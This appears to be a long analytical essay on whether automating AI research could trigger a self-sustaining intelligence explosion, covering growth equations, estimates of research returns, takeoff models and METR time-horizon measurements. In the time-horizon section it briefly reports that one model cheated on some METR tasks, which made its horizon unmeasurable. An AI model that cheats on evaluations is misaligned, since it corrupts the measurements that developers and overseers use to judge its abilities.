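Anthropic gives two reasons to expect less of a barrier. One is that brilliant ideas matter less than people think. Advances like the Transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. On this view, progress would keep accelerating even if AI never acquired good taste. But routine research also uses scarce chips, so someone still has to choose which of many small improvements to test. The eight researchers in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey thought such choices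 made a big difference when they compared ordinary good colleagues with the best ones.

Anthropic's other reason is that taste may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then learns, as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles. The company admits that nobody knows whether today's training methods can produce it. Narayanan concedes that AI may soon overcome the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that his own group found. He also allows in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, could bring a sudden break.

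If the gap is wide, automated coding is one stage in a longer process. Faster coding speeds up research up to a point, and then the pace depends on chips and on the judgement of a few people who direct very large numbers of agents. A company could have an AC for years without a SAR, and progress in coding would be a poor guide to when the SAR will arrive.

If the gap is narrow, AI could replace researchers soon after it could replace programmers. On AI 2027's figures, the software progress multiplier would rise from 5 to 25 in that short time. Most of this increase would come from research taste and the automation of other research work, but the arrival of the superhuman coder would still be a good warning that the increase was about to happen.

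OpenAI's plans imply a gap of intermediate length. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, 18 months after the announcement.

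## When the feedback loop sustains itself

If an AI company no longer needs people for any part of its research, the feedback loop between better AI and faster research runs without them, but it won't necessarily keep speeding up. Each improvement makes the AIs doing the research more productive, but it also uses up an idea, and the next one takes more work to find. Progress keeps getting faster only if the AIs' productivity grows faster than the work needed to find each new idea.

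### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

This is Whitfill and Wu's equation for the quality of algorithms, written in different notation. A is the level of the technology, which for now we can take to be the efficiency of the company's software. R is research effort, δ sets the scale, and λ again allows for duplicated work. β, which is positive, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

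The growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, or δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If the research staff stays the same size, this rate falls as A rises, because the company can make some improvements only once, such as removing duplicated text from its training data. Steady growth therefore requires a growing staff. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research produces the growth but can't sustain it without ever more researchers.

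The parameter r measures how productive research is, as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, r equals λ/β. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and lowers it if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, efficiency keeps doubling at a constant pace.

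If λ is 1 and r is 2, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now doing that work, so they finish in 0.71 of the time the previous doubling took. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, when λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

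### Ten doublings

AI 2027's takeoff forecast used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. AI Futures Project converts these values into doublings that each take about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the median case of its December 2025 model, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improved. These are doublings of the software progress multiplier, not of software efficiency. The two are equivalent in the simple case above because twice as many researchers do twice as much research.

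If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on, or about 3.2 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes about a week, and all ten take 19 months. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 times as long as the first. No real technology can double infinitely many times, so the equation has to fail somewhere as software approaches its physical limits.

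At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and ten doublings take about 26 times as long as the first. If the first again takes six months, the tenth takes more than two and a half years, and all ten take 13 years.

Ten doublings multiply the speed of research by about 1,000, which is more than most takeoff forecasts require. In AI 2027, the research speed multiplier rises from 25 with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2,000 with superintelligence, a little over six doublings. Together, these doublings take 3.0 times as long as the first one in the fast case and 10.8 times as long in the slow case.

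The difference between a self-sustaining loop and one that fades can also be much smaller than this. At an r of 1.05, ten doublings take 8.7 times as long as the first doubling, and at 0.95 they take 11.8 times as long. The first loop would eventually explode and the second would fade, but for years they would look much alike.

A loop below the tipping point also multiplies growth from other sources. If the company doubles its chips, it can run twice as many AI researchers, who improve the software, which lets it run still more of them. With chips growing steadily and r below 1, effective compute doubles 1/(1 − r) times for every doubling of chips, the same formula as for the neutrons in Fermi's reactor. That makes 2 doublings at an r of 0.5, 5 at 0.8 and 10 at 0.9.

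### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the ratio of the two rates. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives an r of 1.07. Each doubling of total research effort then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed for the loop to sustain itself.

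Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden, by Ho and Whitfill, and by Erdil and colleagues. The last two columns below convert each central estimate with the formula for doubling times:

| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 | 21 |
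| Mostly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 | 8.2 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 | 5.7 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 | 3.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the last has a range entirely above 1. It is also the only one that comes close to AI 2027's pace.

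All of these estimates come from years when companies were adding chips as well as people, so some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to larger experiments. Tadepalli gets an r of 1.07 by dividing growth in efficiency by growth in staff alone. Counting experiment compute as a second research input makes total inputs grow faster, which lowers r to 0.80.

A shortage of experiment compute also raises the r needed for the loop to sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu show that an r above 1 is enough only if labour can easily replace compute, with an elasticity of substitution above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, r has to be above 2, and none of the central estimates is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop can't sustain itself on fixed chips unless ideas get easier to find, although it may still produce a large burst of progress.

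The measurements of efficiency itself differ even more. Tadepalli pools four of them and gives half the weight to the falling price of running open language models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. This measurement alone would give an r of 1.36. Another, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, covers only improvements that help equally at every scale. These made training 2.6 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would give an r of about 0.1. A company with a fixed stock of chips might be closer to this low figure.

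### Acceleration from research taste alone

Davidson and Houlden measure the strength of the loop by starting from trends in efficiency and converting every improvement into a number of extra workers. AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit, because it expects better research taste to drive most of a software intelligence explosion. It instead asks whether there would be a taste-only singularity. In a taste-only singularity, once AI does all the research, each doubling of the software progress multiplier takes less time than the last because of better taste alone, with no extra chips and no further gains in coding.

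Whether the feedback loop sustains itself depends on how fast taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. The model's median ratio of 1.2 comes from the formula 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1). Each doubling of software efficiency makes AI's research taste 2^0.248 times as valuable, a gain of about 19%, but makes further progress 2^0.315 times as hard, an increase of about 24%. So each doubling of efficiency takes about 5% longer than the last. The value of research taste doubles only after about four doublings of efficiency, and four delays of 5% make each doubling of that value take roughly 20% longer than the one before.

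In these terms, the median case is fairly close to the tipping point. The loop would sustain itself if taste improved 27% faster with each doubling, or if ideas got harder to find about a fifth more slowly. By the same formula, taste alone would need about 40 doublings of software efficiency, a trillion-fold gain, to double the multiplier ten times. The total of 26 is therefore more useful for comparing models than as a forecast.

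AI Futures Project is very unsure of these values. With Lifland's settings, 38% of the simulations have a taste-only singularity, and 17% speed up at least as strongly as AI 2027. Most of the difference from AI 2027 comes from a lower estimate of how fast taste improves. The group based that estimate on how quickly AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on various measures. Such measures probably exist mostly for skills that are easy to score, so they may be weak evidence about taste.

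Takeoff can be fast in the model without a taste-only singularity, because the stock of chips also grows. The model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder (AC) and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo also shifted towards a faster takeoff. He considers this the best model of its kind, but trusts it less on takeoff than on dates.

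### Partial automation in the models

Models disagree about how much the tasks that people still do hold back the rest, and about whether people ever become unnecessary.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model and Epoch AI's GATE both divide AI research into many tasks, including research on hardware. They first use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much training compute general-purpose human-level AI would need. As AI Futures Project describes them, they then estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of the tasks to doing all of them. With its original settings, Davidson's model predicts general-purpose human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034. GATE also includes the wider economy, where growth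 pays for more AI.

These two models assume that tasks can replace each other fairly well, with elasticities of 0.67 in Davidson's and 0.61 in GATE. When AI does 80% of the work for free, research labour becomes 11 times faster with an elasticity of one third, 62 times faster with GATE's value, and about 130 times faster with Davidson's. At the two higher values, most of the speed-up a company could ever use arrives while people still do a fifth of the tasks.

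Davidson and Houlden skip the period of partial automation and ask what happens once AI has taken over all the research. This makes r easy to apply, but it doesn't explain how a company reaches that point or how fast research is already going by then.

METR's model from February 2026 does the opposite and never reaches full automation. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and one equation describes how software efficiency S improves:

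dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, f is the share of tasks AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter. The factor 1/(1 − f) is the usual speed-up from partial automation. The share f depends on effective compute, and the parameter v controls how quickly it rises.

When f is close to 100%, 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v. With staff and chips fixed, progress can then keep accelerating only if v × α is larger than β. In METR's settings, v × α is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so the feedback loop always weakens eventually. This is partly because METR chose cautious assumptions and left out superhuman research taste.

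In most of the simulations, software still becomes at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035, because companies keep adding chips and, until 2029, double their staff every year. AI research could therefore change radically without passing any tipping point.

### Efficiency and capability

The simple equation treats extra copies of an AI as a substitute for a better AI. Tadepalli points out that, if this were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI either can or can't do.

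AI can then improve in two ways. Its capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and its efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Two elasticities link them to the level of technology. When technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. With chips and human staff fixed, the loop sustains itself only if both of these conditions hold:

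λη/β > 1

λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the earlier requirement that r be above 1, applied to the efficiency of AI labour. In the second, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli calls the left-hand sides the efficiency returns and the capability returns.

If only efficiency improves fast enough, the company has a huge AI workforce, but the tasks people still do hold it up. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Efficiency gains act like growth in the population of AI researchers. Without them, that population stays fixed while ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines the pace of progress.

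The baseline efficiency returns are 1.07, as in the table above. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that an AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that long tasks become rarer at a steady rate. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. If software is credited with 46% of the growth in time horizons, capability returns are 3.45, well above the required 1.

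This makes capability look like the easier condition, but the evidence comes from software and research tasks that a computer can score. The estimate of how common long tasks are depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. More importantly, length may be a poor guide to which research tasks are hard for AI. A model could finish a coding job that takes a person two days and still be bad at choosing between two projects, which an experienced researcher can do in five minutes. If so, AI's capability at research is growing more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

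Tadepalli varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and describe the past. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more solid result. When the simulations were divided into fifths by the speed of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest.

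The model also leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli states, and includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. Adding this limit would make an explosion less likely. Correcting two other omissions could make it more likely. The model never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient AI.

The models differ as follows:

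| Model | Can AI take over all the research? | What makes progress speed up | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model and GATE | Yes, task by task | Automated research on software and hardware | Growing |
| Davidson and Houlden | Yes, from the start | Software efficiency, if r is above 1 | Fixed |
| AI Futures Project | Yes, coding first | Research taste, coding and more chips | Growing |
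| METR | No, only nearly all of it | More chips and staff, with help from automation | Growing |
| Tadepalli | No, only nearly all of it | Efficiency and capability, if both returns are above 1 | Fixed |

### What finishing the coding would change

In these models, whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement in AI helps research and how much harder it makes the next improvement. The conditions don't include a particular level of coding skill. Automated coding could still make research much faster without changing the strength of the loop.

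Suppose each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and the first would take a year if people did all the coding. Ten doublings would then take 26 years. If automated coding made research five times faster throughout, the same ten doublings would take 5.2 years. Each doubling would still take 1.2 times as long as the one before, so the feedback loop still would not sustain itself.

The loop would sustain itself only if gains in coding kept speeding up research after AI had taken over the programmers' work. Limited compute for experiments makes this harder, and even with plenty of compute, the remaining research tasks would limit progress. If coding made up half of all research tasks and people kept the other half, then with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between the two, an unlimited supply of AI coders would raise research output to 5.9 times what the staff could do alone.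 Progress might speed up until output reached that maximum, but would then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

From inside a company, such a temporary acceleration could look just like the start of an explosion. The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 is compatible with either.

If coding were the last thing that people did better than AI, then once AI surpassed them at it, research would no longer have to wait for people, and the AI workforce would begin to grow with every software improvement. Progress would then start to sustain itself if r was already high enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) is already close to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) roughly indicates how likely this order of events is. METR's model makes this order seem more plausible, because it treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. On that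 view, an AI that could run a programming project of several months would already have much of the judgement that research needs.

Automated coding could also strengthen the loop by moving a company towards research that needs less experiment compute, which is one reason Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Under Whitfill and Wu's condition for an elasticity of 1, r has to be above 1 divided by labour's weight. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the requirement from 2 to about 1.4. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models meets the requirement only at the higher weight. Plentiful code would then strengthen the loop, provided that the company didn't soon run out of good ideas that need few chips.

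An early SC might also be a sign of a strong loop without being its cause. In AI Futures Project's simulations, 35% of those in which an SC arrives in 2027 speed up more strongly than the AI 2027 scenario, about twice the share among all simulations. This is partly because the group assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at research taste too. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He thinks takeoff could also be extremely fast if the SC comes late, because companies will have accumulated far more chips by then.

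## Tests of coding and research engineering

To predict when a superhuman coder (SC) or an automated coder (AC) will arrive, most forecasters start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered it the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. The time horizon has grown steadily for years, but METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the newest models, and AI does much worse at some other kinds of programming and research.

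### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

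The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it found a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which makes b about 0.58. On this curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds, though METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

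The ranking of two models can depend on the success rate required. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon of 173 minutes was much shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was slightly longer.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An AI with this horizon has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. METR's testers start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

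### The trend since 2019

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold a year). For models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days (6.9-fold a year), and for those released since 2024, every 89 days (17-fold a year).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Cotra's January prediction that the best models would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, or about half that.

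| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

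The intervals get wider because METR has few tasks that the newest models fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated times for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success, a range of four and a half doublings.

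In November METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them longer or more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. That is faster than the average since 2023 in the January data and slower than the average since 2024, so there is no clear sign that the doubling time is still getting shorter.

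The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact, although some times come from only a few people and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, equal to the typical difference between two testers, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the trend's slope would not change. The slope would change if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether they were.

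The slope also depends on which tasks METR includes. When it added and revised tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because GPT-4's horizon went down and GPT-5's went up. In March, METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Part of the faster growth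 since 2023 may come from this unevenness, so a sudden rise in the time horizon is weak evidence of a sudden rise in ability.

### Whether the trend has to bend upwards

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it will pass a week, a year and a century, but it will never become infinite. Some forecasters argue that it must become infinite, because people can work on projects of almost any length, and an AI that was better than people at projects of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

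A simplified example shows what the dispute is about. Suppose that for each hour a task would take a person, an AI has a 10% chance of making a mistake that it can't recover from. It then completes half of all tasks that take 6.6 hours. The horizon's future depends on how this error rate falls:

| Improvements so far | Error rate falls by 2 points each time | 50% horizon | Error rate halves each time | 50% horizon |
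|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.6 hours | 10% | 6.6 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 8.3 hours | 5% | 14 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 11 hours | 2.5% | 27 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 17 hours | 1.3% | 55 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 34 hours | 0.6% | 111 hours |
| 5 | 0% | no limit | 0.3% | 221 hours |

If the error rate keeps halving, the horizon keeps growing exponentially, but if the error rate reaches zero, the horizon becomes infinite. That last step would look like an enormous jump on a chart, even though the AI's chance of completing an hour of work would have risen only from 98% to 100%.

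Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Besides the argument about infinity, they cited the faster growth since 2024 and suggested that going from one-month to two-month projects takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects.

The blogger titotal criticized this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In titotal's view, the argument shows at most that the horizon must eventually bend upwards, not that the bend has already begun or that it follows this particular curve. Titotal also wrote that the past data don't support the curve, and showed that AI's starting horizon hardly affects the forecast date.

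The last criticism follows from the arithmetic. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. It reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, after 27 months if it starts at one hour and after 36 months if it starts at 3.6 seconds. If every doubling took four months, it would reach 2,000 hours after 44 and 84 months. Making the starting horizon a thousand times shorter therefore adds less than a year if doublings speed up, but more than three years if they don't.

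Lifland accepted several of titotal's criticisms but still thought an upward bend was likely. This is reasonable, since a curve can be badly chosen even if the trend bends. But the argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate. An AI could be better than any person at month-long projects and still fail at more than half of them. Its 50% horizon would be under a month, even though a company would be better off with it than with its programmers.

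The AI Futures Model, which replaced the 2025 forecast, no longer assumes a fixed 10%. It has a setting for how much more effective compute each doubling takes than the one before. METR found that this setting alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. It suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine its value, so it left them out of its own model. The AI Futures Project has also come to rely less on time horizons. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were basing their forecasts mainly on METR's investigation inside Anthropic (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

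### The horizon an automated coder would need

Even with a perfectly steady trend, forecasters would need to know which horizon is long enough. In 2025, Lifland estimated ten years for the SC and Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. The two estimates differ by a factor of 80, or 6.3 doublings, which would take almost two years at the latest pace. Lifland and colleagues consider it possible that no finite horizon is long enough for an AC, in which case extending a steady trend would give no date.

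One reason for the disagreement is that METR's tasks differ from a programmer's job. The tasks come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of the company and have answers that a program can score. Programmers have to find out what colleagues want and keep old code working. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. So a company might need an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks to replace a programmer whose typical assignment takes a week.

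The required success rate is also unclear. An AI that finishes half of its month-long projects would be very useful if a company could easily tell which half, since it could discard the failures and try again. If mistakes went unnoticed until customers lost data, even a 99% success rate might be too low.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at horizons in other fields, including tasks such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. These horizons also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

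### Tests of AI research

In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended research engineering tasks, such as speeding up a program that runs on AI chips or repairing a damaged model. More work could always raise the score, so METR could compare AI with human experts at different time budgets. With two hours each, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* put the leading models of the time between the 10th and 40th percentiles of experts at eight hours.

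The agents made quick progress and then stalled, while people kept learning from their failed attempts. Whether AI had already overtaken researchers in 2024 therefore depended on how much time both were given.

Models soon became too capable for tests of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Once a model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer distinguish it from a much better one, and a company can't tell from the level scores whether progress has slowed. Such tests are good for showing that a model can't yet do something, but much less useful for measuring how far it has passed that point.

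Researchers have since tried to measure work that leaves more room for improvement. For example, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to speed up a training script with help from one of two models. Those with Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight. METR's new task set also includes research work that people have to judge, such as designing evaluations.

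Companies can also measure how often agents succeed at real work that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap at 80% success. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks in September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own research tasks and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. When Naam compares the same models on both sets of tasks, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

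These ratios are uncertain, because METR didn't measure the 26.7 hours. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of them were, no AI could reach 80% success. But a large gap remains at 50% success, which is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than real work.

### Very large programs that are cheap to check

AI does far better on some programming tasks than on the ones METR uses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in spring 2026 that publicly available models had a 50% horizon between one month and several years on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. That is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and Greenblatt had expected a factor of 4. In one public example, Claude worked almost entirely by itself to write a C compiler, a program that translates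 C code into machine instructions.

These tasks suit AI because it can write its own tests and keep working until the program passes them. If it misunderstands something or makes a bad decision, a failing test helps it find the problem, so few mistakes are final. In the simplified example above, this would push the error rate close to zero. Greenblatt thinks the horizon on such tasks is already growing faster than exponentially, which makes them the best evidence so far that growth can outpace the exponential trend. They are limited evidence for programming in general, since most of the extra growth seems to come from how easy the work is to check.

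Greenblatt also tested this with software that coordinates many agents. Two of the projects would each have taken people 3 to 30 years. After one or two hours of instructions from Greenblatt, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project, they matched or beat a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked some features. The code was low quality, and the agents tended to stop before trying harder improvements.

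The AI systems did much worse on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something experts had already optimised. They made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They could test whether a change helped, but they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and made small adjustments instead. They also spent a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

The time horizon here also depends heavily on the required success rate. Greenblatt predicted that by the end of 2026 the 50% horizon on these easily checked tasks would be years to decades, while the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. Most of this gap comes from some tasks being much harder for AI than others, rather than from chance failures on individual tasks. AI could therefore build one program that would take a team years but be unable to finish another that would take a day.

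Little of AI research is this easy to check. Greenblatt's examples of the work that is are writing a fast version of an already specified design, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Checking a change to a full-scale training run takes an expensive experiment, and even a training environment for AI is hard to check, since it can run perfectly and still train the wrong behavior. Greenblatt therefore expects excellent performance on easily checked programming to speed up research only moderately before something else limits it. But if AI could do such tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people, Greenblatt thinks research would speed up enormously, probably through different methods from today's, such as running vast numbers of tiny experiments.

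The same AI thus has very different horizons on different kinds of work. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. With a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 would have a horizon of 4 to 6 hours on company tasks and about 240 hours on the easily checked ones. At the latest doubling time, any one of these horizons would take more than a year and a half to grow that much.

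### Code that people would accept

Passing tests isn't enough for code that a company has to maintain for years. A series of changes that each pass their tests can still leave a project badly designed, and someone has to decide which changes are worth making. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt reports that poor judgement about software is often AI's main limitation on loosely specified programming tasks, and that it lowers code quality even on very well specified ones. Greenblatt also thinks AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

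In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real non-programming tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, though two of them had the highest scores on its own index of AI capabilities.

None of these tests has shown a level of coding ability at which progress suddenly changes. On METR's tasks, the horizon has grown fairly smoothly for seven years. It seems to have grown much faster on large programs that are easy to check, but even there AI still has trouble with work that needs new ideas. AI may fully automate one kind of coding years before another. But a company can only do without its programmers once AI can handle nearly all of their work, so the date of the AC depends mostly on the tasks at which AI improves slowest, which are also the hardest to test.

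## Measured speed-ups of programmers and researchers

Researchers have run trials, surveyed programmers and counted the code they produce to find out how much faster people get their work done when they use AI, which scores on coding tests don't show. The results for late 2025 and 2026 range from 1.04x to more than 4x, largely because the studies measure different things.

### METR's trials

METR ran the best-known trial, from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in code they knew well, as Dubach recounts in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

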